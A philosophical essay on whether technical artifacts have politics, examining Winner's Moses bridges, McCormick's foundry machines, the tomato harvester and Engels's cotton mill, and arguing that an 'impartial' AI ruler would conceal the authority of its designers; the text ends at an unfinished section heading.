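# Political properties of technical artifacts and the power of their designers

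## What it means to call a machine political

The politics of artifacts is a topic in the philosophy of technology. It concerns whether things people make for a purpose, from bridges and factory machines to trained AI models, can have political properties of their own, and if so, what power their designers hold. The everyday view, called the neutrality thesis, is that artifacts are good, bad or political only through the uses people make of them. Whether a hammer drives a nail or breaks a window, the credit or blame goes to the person who swung it.

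In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Langdon Winner summarized the everyday view as "people have politics; things do not." He did not dismiss this view, because looking for oppression in steel and plastic can seem to excuse the people who gave the orders by shifting attention to the hardware. Winner called a more scholarly version the social determination of technology. It holds that what matters is the social or economic system around a device, so a researcher who has found the power holders behind it has explained everything important. Winner granted that this version corrects a cruder mistake, the belief that technology develops by its own inner logic and then shapes society to fit. But he objected that, taken literally, it makes the technical things themselves irrelevant.

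Winner replies that a design can have effects that come before any of the uses its owners profess. People who talk only of tools and uses miss these effects because they judge a device by what is done with it once someone has it. His most famous example is a set of low bridges on Long Island that, on his account, kept buses off the roads to a public beach. Another, which he took from Robert Ozanne's history, is the foundry at Cyrus McCormick II's reaper works in Chicago. In the middle 1880s, while fighting the National Union of Iron Molders, McCormick installed pneumatic molding machines there at an estimated cost of $500,000. Unskilled men could run the machines, so he could do without the skilled molders who had organised the union. The castings were worse than before and cost more. The company abandoned the machines after three years, and by then the union was destroyed. Winner observed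 that the purchase made no sense as a purchase of casting equipment.

McCormick's machines worked as a weapon against skilled molders because of the machines' own properties. A model that only skilled molders could operate would have been no use against them. A defender of neutrality can still fairly say that it was McCormick who used the machines as a weapon, and philosophers still disagree over whether values can belong to things or only to the people around them.

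Winner defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, together with what people do within those arrangements. Calling a machine political seems much less odd under this definition, because the machine does not need to have opinions or favour a party. The foundry machines qualify, although the dispute was between an employer and a union and the machines had no legal force. The definition is so broad that nearly all machines people work with in groups will have some politics. Calling a machine political is therefore not very informative until someone adds which arrangement of power it supports and who chose it.

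Winner distinguished two ways this can happen. In the first, the design or arrangement of a device settles an issue in a particular community, as in Chicago. Such devices are flexible. A similar machine, built or placed differently, could easily have quite different results, so it matters a great deal who can influence the design. In the second, the technology is inherently political. It requires a particular arrangement of power, or at least fits one much better than others, however it is built. Winner's plainest example is the atom bomb, which in his view requires a rigid chain of command under any government. The most important decision about such a technology is whether to have it at all. Winner thought a single system could be flexible in some respects and intractable in others.

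Winner also compared new technologies to legislative acts and political foundings, since all of them establish a framework for public order that outlasts its makers. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) traces this line of thought from the Long Island bridges to later work on software. Lucas Introna and David Wood held that facial recognition systems include some interests and exclude others by design. Taina Bucher considers algorithms a blatant case of political technology because they openly order and filter the world. Longo and Coeckelbergh think this tradition has stayed too close to single objects and their immediate effects. They argue that it has neglected how technologies help to make politics possible, and that it fits poorly with algorithms, which, unlike bridges, are constantly recalibrated.

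### A ruler without a family, a party or a purse

The comparison with a founding would be almost literally true of an AI that governed. An AI ruler here means an AI system whose decisions bind everyone in a community and are backed by enforcement. Such a ruler is still hypothetical, but some parts of government are already automated. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) give the most developed defence of this piecemeal automation in *Rule by Automation*. They define "rule by automation" as any system that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or adjudicating the law. Their examples range from cameras that issue traffic tickets to algorithms that decide on bail and parole.

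The attraction of going further is that an AI system has no family, party or money of its own, so it lacks a whole class of reasons for bending a decision. A mayor may have cousins who need jobs, a minister may owe her post to a party, and a judge may have debts that somebody could offer to pay. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture abstract, argues more generally that people value government by rules partly because humans are prone to bias, favouritism and arbitrariness, and that advanced AI systems do not share the same limitations.

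Such a ruler would offer impartiality. A decision-maker is impartial when it treats people alike, so that swapping who is who would not change the decision. If Ana gets a permit and Ben does not, then Ben would have got it had he been in Ana's circumstances and she in his. A perfectly impartial ruler could still rule badly, and on some views it could wrong the people under it even if it ruled well.

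That last possibility comes from relational equality, the ideal that people relate to one another as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) contrasts it with distributive equality, which concerns how much of some good each person gets. A society could give everyone equal shares of everything and still have lords and servants. Relational egalitarians disagree about what is wrong with that. Some stress disrespect, and others stress unchecked power, meaning power without accountability or democratic control. The related republican tradition, whose best-known living exponent is Philip Pettit, defines domination as subjection to a power that another can use at will, without having to answer for it. Its example is a kindly slave master, who dominates his slave even if he never interferes, because he could interfere whenever he chose.

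Good government does not remove the objection. In *The Pecking Order*, Niko Kolodny (2023) argues that much of ordinary political thinking rests on claims against inferiority, which are claims that no one should stand above or below anyone else. Wilson (2024), in a review of the book with the same title, reconstructs the central step using an ideal state. This state gives people every improvement in their lives they could claim from it, and it uses force only where force is a justified defence. Nobody in it can complain of neglect or assault, but most people would still feel that it owes them a justification for existing. Kolodny's explanation is that some people in it are still above the rest.

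Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system has neither a will nor an agenda, so citizens who depend on it do not depend on anyone's mood and gain nothing by showing deference. They borrow a comparison from Kolodny. Laws inherited from the dead do not make the dead anyone's superiors, because the living have no ongoing social relations with them, and the same is true of an automated system. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) has since written that only natural individuals can stand in relations of inferiority and superiority. He was writing about collectives rather than computers, but his remark supports the same conclusion. By contrast, Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, thinks a superintelligent machine would be a master however kind it was. Sparks and Jayaram allow that their own claims might not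 hold for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will.

If they are right about the machine, though, an AI placed over everyone alike would seem to give a community a government with no human superior. That would be remarkable to anyone who takes relational equality seriously, since even the ideal state could not achieve it.

### The argument

The doubt about this offer concerns the machine's makers. "Makers" here means everyone whose decisions determine what the ruling machine does, both the engineers who train it and the company, ministry or assembly that commissions it. "Authority" means a standing to make decisions that others are expected to obey, whether or not that standing is justified.

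1. An artifact's design can settle a political dispute among the people it affects.
2. An AI ruler's design must settle some such disputes, because impartiality alone does not.
3. The choices of its makers are what settle them.
4. People who settle such matters for all others, without having to answer to them, stand over them in authority.
5. Calling the ruler impartial keeps this out of view.

Therefore an AI ruler that people call impartial hides its makers' authority.

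In a hypothetical case, a dry valley hands control of its only reservoir to an AI ruler. The townspeople want the water divided per person, and the farmers want it divided per acre. Both rules pass the swap test because each gives the same amount of water to anyone in the same circumstances, but they differ on which circumstances count. The ruler's makers build in one of these rules or a mixture of them. The ruler then applies it to every resident without favouritism, but its makers' choice has settled the dispute between the town and the farms.

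Each premise could be false even if the others are true. The claim that designs can settle disputes is partly historical. It would be false if closer study of every case like McCormick's showed that laws, budgets or the people there had settled the dispute and the design had made no difference.

The second premise is stronger because it contains the word "must". It would be false if a full account of impartiality implied a single answer to the valley's question, or if makers could build a ruler that left every such question to the residents.

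Even if the design settles the matter, its makers may not have. The preference for acreage might have come from a statute the ruler has to apply, or from patterns in its training data that nobody examined. The third premise depends on questions such as whether an engineer who never thought about acreage has made a choice about it.

The fourth premise is a claim about what it takes for one person to stand above another, not about engineering, and it depends mostly on the words "without having to answer to them". Sparks and Jayaram consider the objection to their own view that automated systems merely transmit the will of whoever designs or installs them. They concede this for some systems. A bank that writes its own lending algorithm, with no say for customers and no appeal, has encoded the bankers' interests. They deny it for a system that the people's representatives put in place, whose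 decisions citizens can contest, and which gives weight only to factors all can accept. They add that even a ruler like the bank's system has an advantage, since its makers impose their will in general terms set in advance and not case by case. Kolodny, answering a critic's point about customs and institutions, says that people who have more opportunity than others to influence the shared frameworks everyone lives within have greater power over those others, and exercise it through the frameworks. If an AI ruler is a framework in his sense, his remark supports the fourth premise.

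The last premise is that praising the machine as impartial leads people to overlook the authority of its makers. This might not happen. Residents of the valley might know who chose the water rule, and call the ruler impartial only in the sense that it takes no bribes. The makers would then still have their authority, but they would hold it openly. The premise resembles the worry Winner began from, in which defenders of neutrality feared that people who blame machines lose sight of the humans responsible, except that here praise is supposed to have that effect. No one need intend it, since the makers may believe in their ruler's impartiality as sincerely as the residents do.

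## What Robert Moses's low bridges did and did not do

The best-known evidence for the first premise, that a design can settle a political dispute, is a set of road bridges on Long Island, east of New York City. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built parkways there, landscaped roads on which city people could drive to parks and beaches. About two hundred low overpasses cross them. Winner wrote that some have as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. On his account, Moses wanted them low to keep out buses, which stood twelve feet tall. Better-off white families could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, but poor people and Black people, who normally used public transport, could not use the parkways. The bridges would remain long after Moses and his allies were gone.

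The story takes up three paragraphs of Winner's essay and has been repeated much more widely than the rest. The sociologist Bernward Joerges traced it through other scholars' work in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) and found that they changed it as they retold it. In one German article, Moses had become an architect, the parkways had become the only way to the beach, and Winner had grown suspicious of the bridges and looked into them. None of that is in Winner's essay. In 2021 the American transport secretary, Pete Buttigieg, told reporters a version in which the bus carried Black and Puerto Rican children. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, Republican politicians attacked him, several journalists defended him, and then the Washington Post's fact checker, Glenn Kessler, pointed to doubts about the story itself.

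It combines three claims:

- Intent: Moses ordered low bridges so as to keep poor and Black visitors away.
- Design: the bridges were unusually low.
- Effect: the bridges kept those visitors from Jones Beach.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. People who argue about the bridges often treat evidence for one as proof of the rest.

### One witness to an order

Winner took the story of the bridges from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and did no research of his own on them. Caro got the story from two interviews.

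Caro interviewed Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who worked closely with Moses and became chief engineer and general manager of the Long Island State Park Commission. According to Caro, Moses told Shapiro to build the bridges too low for buses to pass. Caro also interviewed Lee Koppelman, a regional planner on Long Island, who recalled driving along a parkway and noticing how low a bridge looked. Koppelman measured the next one against his arm, then bought a yardstick and came back to measure it properly. The bridge was eleven feet high at the curb, where he had expected about fourteen. "I knew right then what the old son of a gun had done," he told Caro.

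Koppelman's measurement of the bridges is evidence about their design. His remark about what Moses had done is an inference from their height, which anyone who measured them could have drawn. Shapiro is therefore the only witness to Moses's intent. Joerges looked for another source, especially an earlier one, and concluded that none existed.

Shapiro received the instruction himself, and as a Moses loyalist he had no obvious reason to invent something that would damage his old chief. But he was talking to Caro decades after the event, and Caro has his critics. Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York at Columbia University, told Joerges that he had sent several generations of students to check episodes in Caro's book, and that many of the episodes looked doubtful or tendentious.

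Jackson also cites a witness who contradicts Caro. In *Buttigieg’s ‘Systemic Racism’ Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, an opinion article, the historian Vincent Cannato reports that Jackson told Kessler in 2021 that Caro was wrong, and that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, had said the height was due to cost. American civil engineers similarly told Joerges that raising the bridges would have been very expensive and that Long Island's other transport links did not justify it. But Vollmer was hardly neutral. He gave Joerges a copy of the furious 23-page reply to Caro that Moses wrote in 1974 and never published.

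One insider remembered an order to build the bridges low, while another remembered the budget as the reason. They could both be right, since a low bridge saves money and also stops buses. If Moses wanted to keep buses out, he would have had no reason to turn down the savings.

Other evidence about Moses makes the order believable without proving it. Caro wrote that Moses vetoed a branch of the Long Island Rail Road to Jones Beach to limit access by poor and lower-middle-class families. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* quotes Caro as also writing that buses needed permits to enter state parks, and that Black groups who chartered buses found the permits very hard to get, especially for Jones Beach. Frances Perkins reportedly said of Moses, "He loves the public, but not as people." But that remark comes by way of Shapiro, Caro and a newspaper writer, so it also depends on Shapiro's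 account.

Joerges granted that Moses shared the racial assumptions of the East Coast establishment but maintained that he never pursued an explicitly racist scheme. That is hard to reconcile with the permits, if Caro was right about them, and Joerges's article does not discuss them. It does cite a 1951 report to the mayor in which Moses complained that the 80-cent one-way fare was deterring visitors and driving low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead. The complaint would be odd if he was determined to keep such families away. But he made it as a public official writing to a mayor, about a quarter of a century after work on the parkways began, so it is little evidence of what he wanted in the 1920s.

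The racial version of the claim has a further problem. As quoted by Joerges, Caro gave class as the reason for restricting access and brought up race in connection with the permits. Winner merged the two. Cannato points out that in 1930 fewer than 5 per cent of the city's residents were African American, and that large-scale migration from Puerto Rico was at least fifteen years away. Most of the people who depended on buses in those years were white workers. Moses may well have also wanted to keep Black visitors out, but a rule against buses would have been a very indirect way to do it, and on Caro's account he could do it directly through the permits.

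It is reasonable to believe Shapiro on the class version of the story, but his account is one man's memory. Writers who present the intent as established fact claim more than Caro's evidence can support.

### Low compared with what?

Koppelman compared Moses's bridges with those over ordinary highways. They are clearly low by that standard, but they are parkway bridges, and other parkways had low bridges too. According to Route Fifty's *New York State ‘Bridge Strikes’ Prompt New Detection Systems* (2015), the stone arches on the parkways of the lower Hudson Valley, north of the city, tend to have clearances of 8 to 11 feet. A state and city fact sheet gives 6 feet 11 inches as the lowest clearance on some New York parkways.

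In *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*, a 2017 article for CityLab, Thomas Campanella examined whether the bridges were low compared with other parkway bridges. Moses's designers had copied their bridges from earlier parkways in Westchester, so Campanella compared clearances on those roads with clearances on the Southern State Parkway, which Moses planned in 1925 as a route towards Jones Beach. The Southern State bridges were substantially lower. As NYC Urbanism reports the figures, they average 107.6 inches on the eastbound side, a little under nine feet, and four of them are below eight feet.

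Unlike Shapiro's recollection, this finding can be checked by measuring the bridges again. It also refutes the simplest defence of Moses, that he built what every parkway builder built, because his engineers adopted a design that was already low and made it lower.

Readers of the same measurements have drawn different conclusions about why the bridges were low. NYC Urbanism combines the measurements with Shapiro's account and the vetoed railway branch and concludes that Moses probably ordered low bridges to keep people out. Cannato replies that a difference in height does not prove prejudice.

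Cost does not explain very well why the Long Island bridges were lower than Westchester's. Westchester's builders had budgets too, so this explanation needs evidence that money was tighter on Long Island or that extra height cost more there. Keeping out buses does not explain the difference very well either. If buses were twelve feet tall, as Winner says, an arch of ten or eleven feet would have stopped them, so the Westchester bridges were already low enough. Going down to nine feet would have helped Moses keep out buses only if the ones he had in mind were a good deal shorter than Winner's.

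Joerges offers appearance as a third explanation. Moses took care to fit each of the low bridges to its surroundings. This would explain why the bridges differed from one another, but not why arches suited to Long Island would be lower than those suited to Westchester.

The design claim therefore holds up, because the bridges were low even for parkway bridges. But this supports the intent claim less than it first appears to, since parkway bridges of ordinary height would also have stopped buses.

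### Why build a barrier where there is already a ban?

Joerges also objected that buses were not allowed on parkways anyway, and this objection has probably done the most to discredit the story. He quotes a letter from Timothy Davis, who studied American scenic roads, on the origin of the rule. The first parkways were long, thin parks with a carriage drive through the middle. Nineteenth-century park authorities kept out heavy wagons and commercial teams, and only rarely admitted horse-drawn sightseeing omnibuses, because such traffic damaged the surface and spoiled the retreat from city business. When motor vehicles arrived, the authorities extended the rule to trucks and buses. Joerges concluded that Moses could hardly have let buses onto his parkways even if he had wanted to, in which case he would seem to have had no need for low bridges to keep them out.

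Omer Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, a law paper on urban highways, argues instead that the physical limit came first and the legal restriction followed. This matches how officials now justify the ban. In a brochure for drivers, CDTC, a transport planning body in upstate New York, explains that parkways are closed to buses and trucks because these vehicles could strike the low bridges. But his order of events does not fit Davis's account of the 1920s, since the rule was older than Moses's roads. Most likely, early designers could build low because the rule kept tall vehicles away, and later officials had to keep the rule because the bridges were low.

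Shapiro told Caro that Moses understood that a structure is harder to undo than a law: "you could change the legislation. You can't change a bridge after it's up." On this view, the low bridges were meant to keep buses out even if a later legislature lifted the ban.

That is a coherent reason to build a barrier where a ban already exists. Authorities did sometimes relax such bans. Joerges mentions one case, although he uses it to show how unusual this was. After long and heated debate, the authorities allowed buses on the parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, George Washington's home. The bus companies had argued that the road followed an old trolley route and that many visitors had no other way to get there. Moses may or may not have known of this case when he planned his first bridges, but Shapiro said Moses was guarding against just this kind of change.

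Moses had also benefited from a gap in the wording of a statute, so he would have known that legislators could close such gaps. Ein Habar repeats Caro's account of New York's highway law, which gave each county's supervisors a veto over where highways went. The legislature had written the law before parkways existed, so it did not mention them, and Moses escaped the veto by building parkways.

Still, Shapiro is the source for both the remark about legislation and bridges and the claim that Moses ordered the bridges built low. The remark shows that Shapiro's story makes sense, but is not independent evidence for it.

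Shapiro's remark makes the intent more believable, but it also implies that the bridges had much less effect, which people who quote it tend to overlook. If Moses did want insurance and the ban then stayed in force, the bridges kept out no one whom the ban had not already kept out, as long as drivers obeyed it.

The bridges do stop vehicles whose drivers do not know about the ban, which no statute can do. On 8 April 2018 a bus bringing students home from spring break drove into an overpass on the Southern State. Six passengers suffered serious injuries and 37 had lesser ones. A police officer said that the driver obviously had not known about the parkway system. Ein Habar takes the crash as evidence that the system still serves its purpose a century later. But the state tries to prevent such crashes. Route Fifty describes its trials of height detectors, cameras and electronic signs meant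 to turn tall vehicles back before they reach a bridge.

### Who got to Jones Beach

The claim about effect is the weakest of the three, at least in its usual form. Buses did go to Jones Beach. Cannato cites a North Shore Bus Company schedule for the summer of 1937 that lists several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens. Jackson told Kessler that visitors could choose among many train and bus routes that avoided the parkway overpasses. Joerges adds that a railway had linked Manhattan and Long Island since 1877 and that a dense network of ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. He also lists the Long Island Expressway, but Moses built it later to relieve congestion on the island, so it is not evidence of how people reached the beach when the bridges were new.

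None of this contradicts Caro, who wrote that buses had to take local roads, which made the trip "discouragingly long and arduous." Winner also wrote only that the bridges limited access. The 1937 schedule disproves only the later retellings, which claim that the bridges sealed off the beach. A critic of Caro's version would need to show that the trip by local roads was not much longer than by parkway, or that the extra time put few people off. Neither Winner nor Joerges gives a figure for the difference in travel time.

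Jones Beach remained overwhelmingly white, as Joerges acknowledges, but there are many possible explanations besides the bridges. Train tickets were expensive, and Moses had vetoed the railway branch. If Caro was right, officials withheld permits from Black groups. The ban kept buses off the parkways whatever the height of the bridges. Joerges remarks that few poor Black visitors seemed to go to Jones Beach even in the 1990s, when many more of them had cars and no politician was trying to keep them out. That would suggest that the bridges never mattered much, but he admits that he did no survey and relied on what correspondents told him.

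If Moses had built every bridge fourteen feet high and changed nothing else, the ban would still have sent buses onto the local roads, there would still have been no railway to the beach, and officials could still have refused permits. The taller bridges would probably not have let any more families reach Jones Beach in 1937. As an official, Moses may have done a great deal to decide who used the beach, but he did most of it with vetoes and rules.

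One effect passes this test. The low bridges made a future change of policy more expensive, because a city that wanted to run express buses down the Southern State in, say, 1960 would have had to rebuild the overpasses as well as repeal the ban. This is a real political consequence, and the one Shapiro described, but it is much less dramatic than the story of a barrier against the poor. Winner names nobody who tried to bring in buses and failed because of the bridges.

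### A dispute that may not end

Steve Woolgar and Cooper replied to Joerges in the same journal with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999). In a message to a mailing list of historians of computing, David Berry (2015) recalled that they printed a bus timetable at the end of the paper and had talked to the editor about publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published."

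Oddly, Woolgar and Cooper did not think that it settled the matter. They warned that siding with Joerges would imply that somebody had established, or nearly established, what Moses really intended. They preferred to treat the story as a kind of urban legend that people will keep telling in new forms and that no evidence can settle. Joerges (1999) replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that an urban legend has no author and hardly ever has a document behind it, whereas this story has both. He also predicted that scholars would cite the story less and less. Buttigieg's press conference 22 years later suggests that Woolgar and Cooper's prediction was more accurate.

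In the same response, Joerges, whom some readers cite as having refuted Winner, admitted that he had never meant his own version to be definitive. He said he had chosen his revisionist historians carefully because he wanted to argue against theories in which designers control society through things, and that he knew better than anyone where his account was open to attack. He had included some of the historical detail only because a reviewer had asked for more proof. Yet in his original abstract he had stated flatly that the bridge story "turns out to be counterfactual."

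Woolgar and Cooper were right that one cannot learn Moses's motives from a bus timetable, but they treated the rest of the story as if it were just as uncertain. The bridges can still be measured, and we know that a company was running buses to the beach in 1937. Only Moses's intent depends on whom one believes, and even that could change if somebody found a letter from the 1920s.

### The foundry compared

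McCormick's molding machines are better evidence of a political motive than the bridges, though most discussions of Winner leave them out. The bridges were cheap and followed custom, so their low height can be explained without a political motive. McCormick's machines were costly and made worse castings than the old method, so their purchase needs a special explanation. Winner, citing Robert Ozanne's history, says McCormick saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men."

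Those words are stronger evidence of McCormick's motive than the poor castings are. The machines were new and largely untested, so he may have expected them to work well when he ordered them and been disappointed. The poor castings are still consistent with that motive, particularly as he gave the machines up once the union was gone.

The McCormick case also separates the designer of an artifact from the person who uses it against others, two roles that the bridge story combines in Moses. Moses commissioned his bridges and decided how high they should be. McCormick, as far as Winner tells it, chose a newly invented machine that was already available. Its inventor may have had no quarrel with molders, even though McCormick used it against them.

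The case for an effect is also stronger for the foundry than for the bridges, because the mechanism is clear: unskilled men could replace the molders. But the molders faced other pressures too. Winner himself says that the episode makes no sense apart from the police repression of Chicago's labour movement and the bombing at Haymarket Square. The union might have collapsed in those years even with the old equipment. As with the bridges, anyone who credits the machines has to show how much they added.

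Winner relied on one historian, Ozanne, for the story of McCormick's foundry, as he relied on one biographer for the bridges. Joerges did not re-examine Ozanne's evidence. He even called the bridges Winner's only immediately plausible example of someone building a social aim into a thing, which is hard to understand if Ozanne was right about McCormick. The foundry should get the same scrutiny that Joerges and Campanella gave the bridges before it replaces them in the argument.

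### Three kinds of proof

Intent, design and effect can differ in practice as well as in theory. If Shapiro told the truth, Moses deliberately built bridges low enough to keep buses out, but they had almost no effect while buses were banned. Even if nobody meant anything by the height, as Vollmer said, the bridges would still block buses if a city later decided to allow them.

Claims about intent, design and effect also need different kinds of evidence. The best evidence of intent is what the makers wrote or said at the time, but Caro has only a recollection. To show that a design is unusual, one must compare it with others of its type, as Campanella did, because almost any design looks unusual beside the wrong comparison. To show its effect, one must ask what would have happened with a different design but the same laws, prices and officials.

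The premise that a design can settle a political dispute needs only the second and third of these. It includes no claim about what anyone intended, and Winner did not think that artifacts needed conspirators behind them to be political. By that standard the bridges, despite their fame, support the premise poorly, because their effect is so hard to find. The foundry supports it fairly well, if Ozanne's history is sound. Intent matters when judging how much blame a maker deserves and whether the maker was exercising power on purpose.

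## Political effects without intent, and machines that need hierarchy

A design can also settle a dispute when nobody meant it to. In the 1970s disabled Americans campaigned against buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing that they could not use. Winner thought these designs came more from long-standing neglect than from any wish to keep disabled people out of public life. An architect who puts steps in front of a town hall may never have thought about wheelchairs, but a wheelchair user still cannot get in to speak at a meeting.

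If designs can have political effects by accident, it is less clear that their makers hold any power over the people affected. Winner's main example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which transformed an industry within a few years. As far as Winner knew, nobody had ever claimed that this was the result of a conspiracy.

### Tomatoes for a machine

According to Carolyn de la Peña (2013), the plant breeder Jack Hanna and the engineer Coby Lorenzen began work on the tomato harvester at the University of California, Davis, in 1949, and their colleagues laughed at them for nearly a decade. The machine cuts whole plants at the ground, shakes the fruit loose and carries it past sorters into bins. Existing tomatoes burst or would not come off the vine. Hanna had to stop judging tomatoes by flavour and learn to "look at a plant mechanically," and he eventually found an oval, thick-skinned variety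 that survived the machine. In 1963 about 60 machines picked one per cent of California's processing tomatoes, and five years later more than 1,450 picked 95 per cent.

Winner reports that machine picking saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton. But a harvester cost more than $50,000, so it was profitable only on a large acreage. It also needed flat fields with steady irrigation, and much of the crop moved to the area around Fresno. By Winner's figures, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the tonnage rose. *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (Carlisle-Cummins, 2015) reports that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years of the machine's release. Despite their different starting totals, both counts leave about 600 growers. Some of those who stopped growing tomatoes may have kept farming, since de la Peña says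 that they included small growers for whom tomatoes were a sideline.

Winner also gives an estimate of 32,000 jobs lost by the late 1970s as a direct result of mechanisation. This figure is less reliable. According to The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle*, which takes the farm workers' side, the harvest employed about 50,000 people in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972, a difference of 32,000. By 1976 the number had risen to 27,000 because farmers had planted more tomatoes.

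The year 1964 is also an unusual one to count from, because it was the last year of the bracero programme, which brought Mexican guest workers to American farms. According to Carlisle-Cummins, the programme supplied 80 per cent of the tomato industry's pickers. The Center for Immigration Studies (2024), an immigration policy group, lists the mechanised tomato harvest among the ways farmers adjusted when the programme ended and wages rose. Friedland and Barton (1975), in *Destalking the Wily Tomato*, also trace the change in the industry to the end of the programme. Without the harvester, growers would have had to pay pickers more or, by some accounts, would have lost the crop to Mexico. Either way, it is doubtful that 50,000 people would have gone on picking tomatoes. Martin (1985), in *Western Farm Labor Issues*, argued more generally that mechanisation had affected the farm labour market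 less than people often assume.

The loss of small growers is easier to attribute to the machine. Higher wages hurt both a grower with forty acres and one with four hundred, but only the larger grower can recover the cost of a harvester.

### Who stacked the deck?

Winner notes that Friedland and Barton cleared the tomato harvester's developers of any desire to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. The loss of small growers may therefore have been an accident, but the purpose of the project was to replace hand picking. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land*, a hostile account in an activist magazine, quotes a university information officer who told the California legislature in 1966 that mechanisation was one of the university's chief research missions. The magazine counted 29 such projects under way, with public money covering 93 per cent of the cost, and said that they aimed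 to eliminate most of the state's 176,000 harvest jobs. The tomato developers expected a labour shortage, however, so they may not have thought they were taking anyone's work.

Winner writes that "the technological deck has been stacked in advance", meaning that existing conditions can lead a new technology to favour certain people even if its designers don't intend it. When Hanna and Lorenzen succeeded in California, some growers already had far more land and credit than others, and the pickers were unorganised. In Winner's view, the state agricultural colleges had favoured large farm businesses for decades. The Agribusiness Accountability Project, an advocacy group in Washington, accused the colleges of abandoning their historic mission to serve rural people. Whatever their motives, anyone who released a large, expensive, labour-saving machine into these conditions would have helped the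 big growers most.

Winner uses the metaphor of a stacked deck for a pattern that built up from many ordinary decisions about research, land and money. The metaphor is misleading in one way, because somebody has to stack a deck of cards deliberately.

At least one of those conditions had little to do with the machine. In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated the gross social return on the harvester's research and development at around 1,000 per cent. By their reckoning, society would still have gained substantially after compensating the displaced pickers for their lost wages. The pickers got nothing because they had no organisation to demand it, unlike McCormick's workers, whose union he had bought his machines to break. With a compensation fund, the pickers would have fared far better under the same harvester. Much of their punishment came from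 the lack of that fund, so Winner goes too far when he calls the machine an embodiment of a social order that rewards some and punishes others.

Andrew Feenberg (2013), in *The Mediation is the Message*, has a more exact term, formal bias, for what happened to the small growers. He contrasts it with substantive bias, which rests on prejudice or false beliefs, as when an official turns away applicants of one race. A formally biased system looks fair and works efficiently but favours some people over others. Feenberg's model is Marx's account of the market, in which people exchange things of equal value and still end up unequal. Such bias can come from the setting, as when an accurate map of a coast helps an invader more than the inhabitants, who already know their way around. It can also come from the design, as with tools shaped for the right hand.

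The harvester was biased in both ways. If every grower faced the same price, the sale passes the swap test, since a small grower with a large grower's land and credit could have bought one too. The price would have favoured nobody if all farms had been the same size. The machine's need for flat ground and the later addition of electronic sorters were matters of design. The Nation cites a projection by the state Assembly's research office that these sorters would displace at least 7,500 workers in one year.

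Formal bias is easy to find, though, because anything with a price favours people with money. An accusation of bias means more when somebody could have designed or supplied the thing differently at a reasonable cost. It therefore needs a comparison, as did the claim that Moses's bridges were low. A town hall with steps and no ramp is a clear case, because it could have had a ramp. The harvester is a harder case, since Winner describes no small, cheap machine that would have done the job, and Hanna and Lorenzen needed ten years to get any machine to work. The university could more plausibly have spent its money on other research or helped small growers to share machines.

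The big growers profited, but that doesn't show that they held power over the small growers and the pickers, since people can profit from a decision they didn't make. Hanna decided what a tomato should be like, not who should grow it. The people who chose what the university worked on have the best claim to have held power, and their power became much plainer in 1979, when lawyers sued the university on behalf of farm workers and others, claiming that it spent tax money for the benefit of a few private interests. The university replied that accepting the charge would mean giving up all research with any practical use. Carlisle-Cummins reports that the plaintiffs won at first and lost on appeal after ten years, but that the bad publicity forced the university to set up a centre for small farms.

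After the lawsuit, nobody in charge of the university's research could claim not to have thought about the people who lost out because of it. Something similar happened to architects. Feenberg describes how society accepted responsibility for disabled people's freedom of movement, and this new right led to a specification for sidewalk ramps. After that, an architect who left out a ramp was making a decision about disabled people, even if she drew the same steps as before.

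An engineer who builds the dry valley's water ruler without thinking about acreage shapes the outcome but doesn't exercise power on purpose, like the architect before the campaign. Once the farmers point out her design's effect, leaving the rule alone is a choice, and it matters whether she has to answer to them for it.

### Engels's cotton mill

Builders can add ramps to steps, and a legislature could have compensated the tomato pickers. An inherently political technology, in Winner's sense, would not allow such adjustments. In his short 1872 polemic *On Authority*, Friedrich Engels argued that modern industry in general is political in this sense.

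Engels was arguing against anarchists who wanted to abolish authority, which he defined as imposing one person's will on another, who submits to it. He asked them to suppose that the revolution had already happened and the workers owned the mills. Cotton would still pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and everybody would have to start and stop work at the hours the steam engine required. Throughout the day, questions would come up in each room that a delegate or a majority vote would have to settle, and everyone would have to accept the decision. Railways need the same precise timing to prevent accidents, and on a ship in danger everyone's life depends on instant obedience to one person. Engels concluded that large-scale industry could not exist without authority.

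Engels's argument proves less than it seems to. The engine requires the spinners to begin together, but not to begin at five in the morning or work for fourteen hours, and he has the workers agree on the hours among themselves. He also counts it as authority when someone loses a vote. The word can be used that way, but it then puts a mill run by its own workers in the same class as a mill run by an owner's overseer. The anarchists answered that they gave their delegates a commission and no authority, and Engels mocked them for thinking that a new name changed the thing. They had a point by the standards of relational equality, because a delegate whom the spinners can dismiss has to answer to them, unlike the owner's overseer.

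The ship is Engels's best case for hierarchy, and even there he speaks of times of danger. Winner adds that a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker. He also points out that in *Capital* Marx, unlike Engels, expected machinery to make the old factory hierarchy obsolete and blamed capitalism for reproducing it.

### Required, or convenient?

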